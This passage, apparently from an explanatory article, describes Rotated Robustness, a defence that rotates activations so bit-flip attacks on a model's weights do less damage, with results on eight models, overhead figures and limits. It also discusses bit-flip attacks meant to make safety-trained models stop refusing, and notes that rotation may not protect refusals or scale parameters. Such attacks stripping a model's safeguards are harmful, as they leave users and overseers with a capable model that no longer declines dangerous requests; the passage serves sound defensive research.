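It may also be poorly suited to attacks on refusal. The sensitivity score works best when a fault makes the model noticeably worse at predicting text, but the flips that Coalson and colleagues chose lowered ordinary accuracy by only about two points, so the damaged layers might not stand out. Comparing activations with those of a clean copy doesn't depend on a general loss of ability, although the test inputs should include harmful requests.

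### Rotating the activations

Signatures and repairs come into play only after a flip has happened. *Rotated Robustness* proposes changing the model beforehand so that each flip does less harm. It targets outlier channels, the few very large activations that amplify any error in the weights they multiply. The method mixes each outlier with other channels and adjusts the weights to compensate:

$$xW = (xQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

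Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $W$ is the weight matrix, and $Q$ is a rotation, which changes the individual numbers in a vector but not the vector's length. The product is unchanged except for small rounding errors from storing the new weights in eight bits.

With two channels, a rotation can turn $(6, 0)$ into about $(4.24, 4.24)$. If the rotation spreads the 6 evenly over 4,096 channels, each receives $6/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.09. An error in one weight is then multiplied by 0.09 instead of 6. Other channels also contribute, so the actual numbers are larger, but no single channel dominates as strongly as before.

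The researchers tested eight models with 125 million to 14 billion weights, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They chose harmful bit flips separately for the protected and unprotected versions and counted how many it took to make a model collapse.

| Model | Flips before collapse, rotated |
|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion weights) | 99 |
| The other six | No collapse within 100 |

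The unprotected models collapsed after 2 to 18 bit flips. A seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model protected by rotation stayed close to its normal accuracy on three ordinary tests after 100 flips. In the stress test with random flips, none of the four rotated models collapsed in 1,000 trials.

Much of this protection seems to come from rotation in general. An existing rotation method, designed for compressing models, also prevented collapse within 100 flips in the five largest models. The new method did better in the three smallest, where the older one failed after 40 to 80 flips.

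Rotation added moderate overhead. In the four models timed on an NVIDIA H200, it increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, the time to read a request by 5% to 14%, and the time to produce a token by 0.5% to 10%. Unlike a signature check, rotation requires no alarm or repair.

However, the attacker in these tests could change only the main weight matrices. Rotation doesn't protect a model's scales or some of its other parameters. This could matter for safety behavior, because damage to scales reduced refusals in the simulations by Horvath and colleagues.

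The tests also measured whether the model collapsed, not whether it stopped refusing. An attacker who wants a capable model that no longer refuses would choose different flips, and these may depend less on outlier channels. The number format could matter too, because the tests used eight-bit integers, while Coalson and colleagues attacked 16-bit models, where one flip can multiply a weight by 65,536. Spreading one channel over 4,096 others reduces that channel's effect on an error by a factor of 64 at most, which is small by comparison. Testing whether rotation protects refusal would require repeating the bit-flip attack on a rotated, safety-trained model and measuring both its refusals and its ordinary abilities.
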